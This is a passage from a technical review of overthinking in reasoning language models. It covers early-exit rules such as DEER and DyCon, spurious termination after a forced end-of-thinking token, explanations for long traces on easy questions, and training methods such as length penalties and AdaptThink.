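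Caldarella and colleagues also had a language model classify 4,842 harmful traces on questions with images by cause. The main causes were misreading the picture and drawing conclusions that did not follow. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any test. One model correctly counted six bricks, then wrongly claimed that two were missing on the right and answered five. Another correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although it also wrote that herring would increase.

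A simple rule stops the trace when the forced answer has stayed the same for $K$ consecutive steps. Stopping after five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised the harmful overthinking rate from 10.1% to 18.4%. Stopping after two cut the average trace to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The rule can make harmful overthinking more common because an unchanged answer is only a rough sign of a settled one. An answer may go from right to wrong, stay wrong for five steps, and return to right later, so stopping after those five steps makes the wrong answer final.

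### The best that any stopping rule could do

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* partly avoids the problem of lucky guesses by sampling 16 answers at every point where a reasoning trace is cut. The study covers six models, including gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 models and three distilled DeepSeek models. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 963 questions, and the researchers cut the traces into steps of roughly 256 tokens.

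Besides the Overthinking Ratio, the share of the trace after its best cut, the study measures the accuracy lost by continuing from that cut to the end:

$$\text{Accuracy Degradation}=P(k^*)-P(n)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers after $k$ steps, $k^*$ is the best cut, and $n$ is the end of the trace. These are the averages over the six models:

| Test | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
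|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

MATH500 was the easiest test for these models, and on it they wrote the largest share of unnecessary text and lost the least accuracy.

The Overthinking Ratio and Accuracy Degradation are both somewhat too high. Even if accuracy stays flat from some point on, random variation will make one cut look better than the end, and the method will count that cut as the best. Using only four of the 16 answers at each cut raised the average Overthinking Ratio to 74.7% and the average Accuracy Degradation to 11.1 points. The estimates were still falling between 12 answers and 16, so a larger sample would probably lower them further.

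The study then asked how well three kinds of control could do with perfect information. Routing decides for each question whether the model writes a full trace or none, much as Lugoloobi and colleagues' router chose among models and effort levels. Fixed budgets set a token limit for each question before the model starts. Early exit can stop each trace at any cut, so two traces for the same question can end at different points. For each kind of control, the researchers calculated the highest average accuracy available within an average token budget $B$:

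$$F(B)=\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} r_u(a_u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} c_u(a_u)\le B$$

Each $u$ is a question or, for early exit, a single trace, and $a_u$ is the stopping choice for it. That choice has accuracy $r_u$ and uses $c_u$ tokens.

| Control | Share of full token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
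| Fixed budgets | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | about 81% |

Full reasoning reached 72.3% accuracy. Routing saves relatively little because the models averaged only 36% accuracy without a trace, so most of the questions they could solve still needed one. Early exit does best partly because two traces from the same model on the same question differed in Overthinking Ratio by 20 percentage points on average.

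At their best, early exit must do at least as well as a token limit, and a token limit at least as well as routing. Early exit can reproduce any token limit, and a token limit can reproduce either routing choice by being zero or very large, so only the sizes of the gaps are informative. The gap in favour of early exit is probably too large, because the method with the most stopping points to choose from benefits most from random variation. The best possible results for all three were also calculated using the answer key. The researchers tested one published method of each kind, and each fell short of the best possible result for its kind.

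### Rules that stop without an answer key

A practical rule has to judge from the model's behaviour whether its answer is good enough. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, proposed a rule called DEER that needs no extra training. Whenever the model is about to write "Wait", the software has it write a trial answer instead. It then calculates the model's confidence in that answer:

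$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v} p_i(v)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and $\max_v p_i(v)$ is the probability of the most likely token at position $i$. If $C$ exceeds a threshold of about 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise, the software deletes the trial answer and lets the trace continue. On a problem that asked for an infinite sum in terms of two others, DEER stopped after 1,037 tokens with the correct answer, $p-q$, while the unrestricted response took more than 5,000 tokens.

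In the first tests, on four distilled DeepSeek models, DEER shortened responses by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the version that Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) later published, which covers 11 models and ten benchmarks, responses were 19.1% to 80.1% shorter and accuracy was 0.3 to 5.0 points higher.

DEER's accuracy gains in the first tests probably depend on the settings. The models always chose the most probable token, which can trap them in repetition, and they had a limit of 16,384 tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the unrestricted model kept checking two conflicting results and never gave an answer. DEER would improve accuracy by making the model answer in such cases, even if it didn't help in any others. Under these settings, the unrestricted 7-billion-parameter model solved 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. *DyCon* (Tu, Li et al., 2026) reports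 50.0% for the same model without DEER and 49.2% with it.

Tu and colleagues also developed their own method, DyCon, which estimates how much reasoning remains. At each paragraph break $s$, they count the tokens from there to the end of the trace, $r_s$, and put the logarithm of this number on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$d_s=\frac{\ln(1+r_s)-m_0}{m_1-m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the smallest and largest values of $\ln(1+r_s)$ in the data. A linear probe was trained on traces for 600 mathematics problems to predict $d_s$ from the hidden state at the break. It accounted for about 80% of the variation in $d_s$ on new problems.

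DyCon never forces the trace to end. Instead, it lowers the scores of words such as "Wait" that usually start another check. A word's score before the conversion to probabilities is $z$, and $m$ is how far it lies above the average score in the vocabulary. When the estimate $\hat{d}_s$ is below a threshold, the new score is

$$z'=z-(1-\hat{d}_s)\,m$$

Above the threshold, DyCon subtracts $(1-\hat{d}_s)\sqrt{m}$ instead, which is a smaller reduction for words well above average. The model can therefore keep checking when much work seems to remain, and becomes less likely to check again as the estimate falls.

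Tu and colleagues call $d_s$ difficulty, but it measures how much more the model will write, including any overthinking. In DeepSeek-R1-Preview's response to 2 plus 3, for example, everything after the first solution would count as remaining difficulty. A probe trained on such traces could learn to treat overthinking as difficulty, and so preserve the overthinking it is meant to reduce. DyCon's target falls by definition as the end of the trace approaches, which also explains why its estimate falls during the trace while the output of Lee and colleagues' difficulty probe barely changed.

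### Where the exit rules fail

Tu and colleagues compared both methods on several models and benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy and average number of tokens for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Unrestricted | DEER | DyCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9%, 1,494 | 95.7%, 1,037 | 95.7%, 1,098 |
| MATH500 | 96.2%, 6,749 | 94.6%, 5,508 | 96.2%, 6,092 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.3%, 21,493 | 66.7%, 12,728 | 86.7%, 18,867 |
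| AIME 2025 | 76.7%, 22,708 | 70.0%, 13,342 | 76.7%, 21,100 |

On GSM8K, DEER saved 24% to 50% of the tokens across four models and never lost more than one point of accuracy. On AIME, it lowered accuracy in six of eight comparisons and raised it in none, with an average loss of about five points. These losses are too consistent to dismiss, although one of them, a fall from 83.3% to 66.7%, amounts to only five problems, and Tu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

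DyCon avoided losses on AIME in all four models, but it saved much less there, between 4% and 19%. Its probe seems to matter. When Tu and colleagues lowered the scores by a constant factor in DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 50.0% to 33.3%, whereas the full method reached 53.3%.

One reason for DEER's losses may be that confidence in a trial answer is a poor guide in some models. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident, so DEER also requires them to produce the end-of-thinking token themselves after the trial answer. The paper found that on MATH500 this test alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. Asking for an answer therefore seems to bring out a useful stopping signal that the model does not act on in its ordinary trace.

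A much simpler alternative to exit rules is to stop every trace at the same token limit. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared the two methods on four models and five benchmarks, counting the compute used for trial answers. They allowed both methods the same maximum share of questions that full reasoning answers correctly but stopping early does not. Neither method was better in every case. Although early exit has a large advantage under perfect information, real exit rules therefore do not always beat a fixed limit.

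### When the end-of-thinking token doesn't end the reasoning

DEER and similar methods assume that a model stops reasoning once the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption often fails. The model keeps reasoning in what should be its final answer, and later produces a second end-of-thinking token of its own. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination.

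They tested four models on five benchmarks, using DEER and DynaSoR, which asks for an answer at regular intervals and stops when the answers agree. The rate of spurious termination depended strongly on the model. With DEER, it averaged about 1% for Qwen3-14B, 2% for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 34% for QwQ-32B. Spurious termination never occurred when the model ended its trace by itself.

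The extra text looks like a continuation of the interrupted trace. In the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, its length correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens DEER had cut. The extra text often contained "Wait", which hardly ever appeared after the second end-of-thinking token. On MATH500, spurious termination was rare when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace, but occurred in about 40% of cases when it removed more than nine-tenths.

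This reduces the savings, because papers on early exit may count only the tokens in the trace. Koh and colleagues' averages make it possible to add the tokens in the final answer, though not those in the discarded trial answers:

| Model with DEER | Saving in the trace | Saving in the whole response | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 1.5B | 26% | 19% | 51.7% | 42.5% |
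| Distilled DeepSeek, 14B | 22% | 4% | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32% | 26% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 9% | 83.1% | 83.2% |

To find a cause, Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the inserted token while it wrote its answer. In the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, this cut spurious termination from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved answer length. Increasing attention to the token ten places earlier had no clear effect, so weak attention to the inserted token seems to be part of the cause. The change helped QwQ-32B much less. That model also produced a second end-of-thinking token in 60% of responses when the software skipped the trace altogether, which suggests that it learned this behavior in training.

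Some of the continued reasoning was useful. On the 99 MATH500 questions where the 14-billion-parameter model had reasoned past the inserted token, increasing its attention to the token lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. On 44 such GSM8K questions, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 68.2%. DEER had probably stopped many of these traces too soon, and the model finished the reasoning in its answer.

A simpler fix worked about as well on average. When the software added a phrase announcing the final answer just before the end-of-thinking token, spurious termination in the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 0.1% and the average answer length fell to 444 tokens. The share of tokens saved over the whole response rose from 4% to about 21%, but accuracy was 74.6%, still 2.3 points lower than with full reasoning.

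## Why models keep reasoning on easy questions

When forced to answer partway through its reasoning, a model often gets an easy question right long before it would have stopped on its own. Researchers have attributed the extra reasoning to imitation of long traces, a weak ability to stop, self-doubt, and training that does not penalize extra tokens. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

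### Tokens that cost nothing

Wang's stopping condition weighs the expected gain from more reasoning against its cost. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers sets that cost to zero. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 99.5% of the time if it stops after a short calculation, and 99.7% of the time if it writes another 600 tokens of checks. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token costs $c$, the checks pay when

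$$0.997-0.995>600\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c<\frac{0.002}{600}\approx 0.0000033.$$

With no penalty per token ($c=0$), the checks are always worth running, even if they took 6,000 tokens for the same gain. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the checks would add a total penalty of 0.006 for a gain of 0.002, so stopping would be better.

Developers could penalize length indirectly through the discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks the reward for every token that comes before it. With $\gamma=0.99999$, 600 extra tokens would reduce the reward by 0.6%, three times the gain from the checks. But Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1, which removes the penalty.

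This arithmetic explains why training doesn't shorten traces on easy questions. It doesn't explain why they would get longer on a question the model always gets right, where extra tokens gain nothing. Under GRPO, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets a score relative to the other attempts at the question:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If every attempt at a question is correct, every score is zero and the question has no direct effect on the model. At a success rate of 99.5%, a group of 32 attempts is entirely correct about 85% of the time. In most of the remaining groups, one attempt fails and scores about −5.5, while each correct attempt scores about +0.18. Easy questions can therefore push a model towards longer traces if its shorter attempts fail slightly more often, but only occasionally.

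In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly on every attempt at the start of training, then tracked the length of its responses. The responses still got longer, on both training and held-out questions. Words such as "however" and "wait" became more common on easy and hard questions, but increased more on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on hard questions rewards hesitation and checking, and that these habits spill over to easy questions because the same network handles both. The model may also have failed some of the easy questions later in training, so the reward could have acted on them directly too. Such failures should be rare, though, so spillover is the more plausible main cause.

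Fatemi and colleagues also trace the growth to hard questions, by a different argument. They analyse PPO, an older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. With the usual settings, the average loss on a response of $T$ tokens is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the reward that training expected, and $\lambda$, usually 0.95, sets how far back from the end of the response the credit or blame reaches. For a wrong answer $R$ is negative, so the loss is positive and shrinks as the response gets longer. Training therefore punishes short failures more heavily than long ones, and for correct answers it reinforces short responses more strongly. GRPO has a related effect, because it lowers the probability of the tokens in a failed response, including the token that ended it.

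Their experiment is weaker than the derivation. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, and found that the loss fell as responses got longer. But under the formula, the loss falls whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause. The run also included no easy questions.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen responses. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5,483 tokens on MATH500, while DeepScaleR, the same model after further reinforcement learning, averaged 3,102 and was more accurate. A limit on response length during training probably contributed, because a response that hits the limit before answering gets no reward, which discourages very long traces. The starting point also matters, because the distilled model already wrote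 very long responses, whereas Wu and colleagues observed the growth in length when training started from a base model, which had no reasoning training.

### Long reasoning as a habit

Models can learn to write longer traces by imitation, without any reward. Wu and colleagues saw the same growth in trace length on already-solved questions when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Response lengths on S1-Bench also cluster by model family, which suggests a learned style. If long reasoning is a habit, the traces of models trained to reason should contain more checking and hesitation than those of ordinary models, whether or not it helps.

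Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of text and image questions. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours each response contained. Three were much more common in the reasoning models, with ranges that cover the different benchmarks:

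| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% |
| Expressing doubt or confusion | 25–85% | 4–28% |

Planning hardly differed on the mathematics and general-knowledge tests, at around 90% for both groups.

To see whether a behaviour $b$ goes with success, they calculated its "lift":

$$\text{Lift}(b)=P(\text{correct}\mid b)-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not }b).$$

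On text questions, responses that contained a self-correction were correct 12.4 percentage points more often than those without one. Accuracy differed by only 1 point between responses that considered alternatives and those that didn't, and responses that expressed doubt were correct 13.9 points less often. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was associated with the largest increase in accuracy among the highlighted behaviours, 79.6 points, but it was no more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

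That last result is nearly circular, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it marked the responses and was unlikely to call a confident wrong answer well calibrated. The figures for the other behaviours are less affected, but they combine easy and hard questions, and a model has more to doubt and correct on hard ones. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 MATH500 questions and compared responses to the same question. With reasoning on, accuracy was 27 points higher in responses that included self-correction, 5 points higher in those that considered alternatives, and less than 1 point higher in those that expressed doubt.

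Self-correction can help models reach the right answer. On MATH500, reasoning models answered correctly in 40.8% of the responses that contained a reasoning failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the reasoning models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. Looking for mistakes helps when there are mistakes to find, but models make almost none on a question like 2 plus 3. The comparison can't show whether reasoning models learned this habit through reward or imitation, since their training could include both.

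*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2026) separated the two by comparing nine reasoning models with their base models. Four were trained with reinforcement learning alone, four were distilled DeepSeek models, and one, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types, using a small network that groups similar hidden states. For each type, they trained a direction that produced that type of reasoning when they added it to the base model's hidden states. They then let the base model write the answer. Wherever the base model disagreed with the reasoning model about the next token, they identified the type of reasoning from the reasoning model's hidden states and added the matching direction to the base model's.

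For the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap with their base models. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, accuracy on grade-school problems was 69.5% for the base model, 95.5% for the hybrid and 97.2% for the reasoning model. Only 5% to 12% of tokens needed steering. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap. That average seems to include QwQ-32B, because the figures for the four distilled models alone average about 8.5%.

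Controls support the method. With randomly chosen reasoning types, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs they tested, and with random directions it did worse than the base model. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that the method finds poor directions for those models.

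If this is right, a base model can already check an answer, and reinforcement learning makes it check more readily. Overthinking on easy questions would then mean that the model has learned to check at the wrong times. But Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't test whether the hybrid also matched the reasoning model's trace lengths or stopping points.

### Whether models can stop when told to

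A model might also keep reasoning because it has little control over stopping. Koh and colleagues found that some models kept reasoning after software inserted the end-of-thinking token, although this was most common when the software had removed most of the trace. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the request to stop comes before any reasoning has begun.

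They tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash under up to six conditions:

| Condition | Trace | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Nothing |
| 2 | Off | Nothing |
| 3 | Off | "Think step by step" |
| 4 | Off | Permission for a very short lead-in, with no explanation |
| 5 | Off | An instruction to give the answer without any reasoning |
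| 6 | Off | The opening of the reply, "The answer is", with an answer box already begun |

Gemini 3 Flash had no "off" setting, only "minimal", and condition 6 covered only the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The questions came from two yes-or-no tests, two multiple-choice tests and two open-ended mathematics tests.

Lei and colleagues measured the text before the final answer in three ways. The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain only an answer. Question–pre-answer relevance is a score from a text-embedding model for how closely the text relates to the question, with zero for responses that have no such text. The explicit inference rate is the share of responses in which GPT-5.5, acting as judge, found at least one step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question didn't count. On a sample of 600 responses, the judge's decisions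 agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

The next table combines the explicit inference rates for all the models with accuracy for the four that went through condition 6:

| Answer format | Reasoning present, trace off | Reasoning present, told not to reason | Accuracy, trace off | Accuracy, told not to reason | Accuracy, answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
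| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

Lei and colleagues use "thinking inertia" for the reasoning that persists despite these controls and becomes more common as the range of possible answers widens. In condition 2, the prompt asked only that the final answer be put in a box, so a model that showed its working did not ignore an instruction, although the name suggests disobedience. Condition 5 is the real test of compliance, and the models complied almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions and mostly on multiple-choice ones.

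Models often failed the test on open-ended mathematics, where working helps. Telling them not to reason lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the table, or about 15 across the five models whose reasoning can be turned off completely. The inference rate also counts one line of arithmetic the same as a thousand tokens of repeated checks, so it measures whether a model shows any working but not how much of it is unnecessary.

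To separate the answer format from the subject matter, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and gave them to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning trace turned off. When a question proposed an answer and asked if it was correct, the share of responses with explicit reasoning fell from 87% to 37%, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 78.9% against 77.8%. When a question offered no options, the share was 90% and accuracy fell to 52.6%. A guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and far less often with four or more options, so the model probably lost something by skipping the working, even though its accuracy held steady.

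Weak control over length does little to explain long traces on easy questions. With its reasoning trace turned off, Qwen3-8B answered S1-Bench questions briefly and almost perfectly, even though it wrote far more by default.

### Questions that call for a short reply

Some questions deserve a short reply because they can't be answered as asked. They test whether a model that has spotted the problem acts on it. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026; DNR stands for "Don't Reason") collects 150 such prompts. Some refer to documents that don't exist, contain contradictory arithmetic, or lack the information needed to answer. Others surround a simple question with irrelevant detail.

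People found the prompts fairly easy. Researchers at the company that developed the benchmark averaged 82% accuracy on a sample of 25, and 60% of their replies used ten words or fewer. Reasoning models from early 2025 wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o and mostly scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in four of the five categories.

Those scores exaggerate the failure, because Bamgbose and colleagues allowed only 1,000 tokens, so a model that reached the right reply later got no credit. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini outperformed GPT-4o on average when the models had instructions on how to handle flawed questions and no token limit. Lowering the effort setting without such instructions made little difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recognised that a question was unanswerable in 12% of cases at high effort and 14% at low effort.

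In one example from Bamgbose and colleagues, a recipe needs 200 mL of milk, with 60% going into the batter and the rest split equally between frosting and glaze. The problem also says the frosting uses 70 mL, although an equal share would be 40 mL. A distilled DeepSeek model remarked near the start of its trace that this was "a bit confusing", then wrote more than 29,000 tokens. When instructed to avoid such traps, it answered correctly in 2,760 tokens. Bamgbose and colleagues suggest that reasoning models "might not trust their intuition", which fits the trace, but they did not test why the model kept reasoning.

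Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, measured how often models spot the flaw. They removed a necessary fact from grade-school problems, so that the originals served as a comparison:

| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, fact removed | Replies that point out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
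| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

All three reasoning models wrote more than twice as much when the question had no answer. But o1 also identified the missing information more often than GPT-4o did, so a model can reason at length and still point out the problem.

GPT-4o then read the traces of four reasoning models paragraph by paragraph and marked where each trace first expressed doubt that the question could be solved. This doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average in the second paragraph, and in 83.3% of the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's traces, at about the fourth. On questions such as "What is the value of $\ln(a+b)$?", with no values given for $a$ and $b$, it appeared in every trace from all four models. Yet DeepSeek-R1 expressed this doubt in only 6% of its final replies, after an average of 4,757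 tokens.

These suspicion rates cover only the flawed questions. If traces for sound questions also often include doubts about missing information, an early doubt is partly a stock phrase and is weaker evidence that the model recognized the flaw. This matters little for the formulas, where the missing values are obvious. The models clearly detected the problem there and kept reasoning.

Fan and colleagues suspect that models reason at length on questions with missing information because they were trained by reinforcement learning without adequate limits on length, or distilled from models that were. A more specific reason is that if every training question has a known answer, replying that there isn't enough information is never rewarded, while a guess sometimes is. If the reward also doesn't penalize length, even a 1% chance of guessing right justifies any amount of further writing. This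 explanation doesn't apply directly to questions like 2 plus 3, where a model that stops early still gets the full reward.

Their fine-tuning experiment supports the habit explanation more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model, on just 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote much longer responses to grade-school problems, including those with no missing facts, and pointed out missing facts less often.

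### Self-doubt

Zhang and colleagues attributed the long responses on S1-Bench to self-doubt because of high entropy, which could equally reflect a choice of wording. In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much overthinking comes from doubt. A judge model labelled a trace as self-doubt if the reasoning model repeatedly verified information that was already correct. On MATH500, about 60% of the traces from DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model got that label. But the label only describes the repeated checking, so it can't explain why the model does it.

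Peng and colleagues' remedy was to prompt the model to check whether the question contains everything it needs and, if so, to answer in as few tokens as possible. This cut length by 37% on average across four models and three mathematics tests. Any request for brevity might do that, whether or not doubt is involved. The label even became more common on grade-school problems, rising from 5.9% to 17.2% of traces.

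The best evidence for self-doubt comes from *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Across three 32-billion-parameter models, 84% to 89% of traces proposed only one distinct answer, but the average trace proposed an answer about eight times. Each time, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the hidden states for high and low ratings separately, then took the difference to get a confidence direction.

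Adding this direction at the point where the model proposed an answer lowered the probability that the next word was "Wait" or something similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. Continuing to add the direction from that point on shortened responses by about 1,300 tokens, and continuing to subtract it lengthened them by about 2,500. An internal signal related to stated confidence can therefore affect whether a model stops.

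It's less clear that this confidence signal normally determines when the model stops. Without steering, the model's stated confidence correlated at only 0.22 with whether it stopped at that proposal, comparing proposals within the same trace. Because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome that happens once per trace, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.57, so the link is modest rather than negligible. A second direction, extracted from the difference between final and earlier proposals, changed the probability of "Wait" about as much as the confidence direction did but barely moved stated confidence. A model can thus become more likely to stop without stating much higher confidence. The confidence direction might also work through style, if confident sentences in the training text usually came just before a conclusion.

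Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 kept writing on many general-knowledge questions even though their probe predicted its answer with high confidence throughout the trace. This is evidence against doubt about the answer as a general cause of continued reasoning. Doubt may still prolong some traces, particularly on harder questions, but it remains a conjecture as an explanation for easy ones.

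The two best-supported explanations are that training doesn't penalize extra tokens and that models learn to reason at length from hard problems or copied traces. The first explains why training doesn't remove unnecessary reasoning, and the second explains where much of it comes from. Researchers could test how much carries over from hard problems by training two copies of a base model in the same way, one on easy and hard questions and the other on easy questions alone. If carryover is the main cause, only the first copy's traces should grow much longer on easy questions.

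## Training models to reason less on easy questions

If models write long traces because training doesn't penalize length and because they learned from long examples, developers can change both. They can lower the reward as a response gets longer, or train the model to skip the trace on some questions. Both kinds of method cut response length on mathematics benchmarks, often by about half, with little loss of accuracy. Most have had weaker results on trivial questions from other subjects.

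### Lower rewards for longer answers

In a simple form of the length penalty, a correct answer earns less the longer it is:

$$r=y\left(1-\alpha\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the response length in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the longest response that training allows, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly length is penalized. A wrong answer gets zero reward at any length, so the model can't gain by giving up quickly.

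Under GRPO, the penalty matters most on questions that the model always gets right. Without it, such a question has no direct effect on the model. With it, the attempts differ only in length, and the score of attempt $i$ becomes

$$\hat{A}_i=-\frac{L_i-\text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}.$$

When all attempts at a question succeed, normalizing their rewards cancels out the length penalty's weight $\alpha$, so even a tiny penalty pushes the model towards its shorter attempts at full strength. When some attempts fail, the failures account for most of the spread in rewards, and a small penalty has little effect. A small length penalty therefore acts mainly on easy questions, although it contains no measure of difficulty.

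Arora and Zanette (2025) published an early method of this kind, in which a single number controls the strength of the penalty. Laser-D and ShorterBetter, also from 2025, belong to the same family. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied their own implementation of Arora and Zanette's method to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose slightly on all three mathematics tests. Responses became 21% shorter on MATH500 and 16% shorter on AIME 2024, but on GSM8K, the easiest test, they grew from 682 tokens to 756.

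A large penalty can also destabilise training. *To Think or Not to Think* tested the reward $r=y-L/L_{\max}$, which penalises length in wrong answers as well as correct ones. With a limit of 6,144 tokens, a correct answer of 900 tokens scores 0.85, a correct answer that fills the limit scores 0, and a wrong answer of 200 tokens scores −0.03. A long correct answer therefore scores barely higher than a short wrong one. Qwen3-4B trained with this reward first gave shorter responses without losing accuracy. Later its responses grew again, mainly because the wrong ones got longer. The paper conjectures that continued pressure to shorten responses damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it wrote incoherent text on more and more questions.

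### Learning when to skip the trace

A length penalty shortens traces but doesn't remove them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether easy questions need a trace at all by running the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500 with and without one. On the three easiest of the five levels, accuracy was about the same either way, and on level 1 it was slightly higher without a trace. They therefore tried to train the model to answer without a trace as often as possible while maintaining overall accuracy.

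Their method, AdaptThink, works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers each of about 40,000 mathematics problems 16 times. The share of correct answers to problem $x$ is $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$.
2. At each training step, the model answers a batch of problems 16 times each. The software chooses the first token at random. Half the time it is the end-of-thinking token, which produces a no-think response, and half the time it is a usual opening word such as "Alright". The model writes everything after that.
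3. Each response $y$ gets a score,
$$A(x,y)=\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{no-think}]+R(x,y)-\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x),$$
where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus $\delta$ for skipping the trace is 0.05.
4. Training makes responses with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step.

AdaptThink needs the forced first token because the original model almost never starts with the end-of-thinking token, so without it there would be no no-think responses to reward. Ordinary GRPO shortened the same model's MATH500 responses to about 3,500 tokens before they slowly lengthened again, whereas AdaptThink brought them below 2,000.

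The bonus works as an allowance for lost accuracy. On a given problem, training favours the no-think response only if

$$\bar{R}_{\text{no-think}}+\delta>\bar{R}_{\text{trace}}\quad\text{and}\quad\bar{R}_{\text{no-think}}+\delta>\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}.$$

So skipping the trace wins if it costs less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. A model that adds 2 and 3 correctly 99% of the time without a trace and 99.7% of the time with one should learn to skip it. This is a measure of model difficulty, because it depends on how much this particular model gains from reasoning. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model:

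| Test | Original, with a trace | Original, no trace | After AdaptThink | Share of no-think responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9%, 682 | 85.1%, 283 | 91.0%, 309 | 99.6% |
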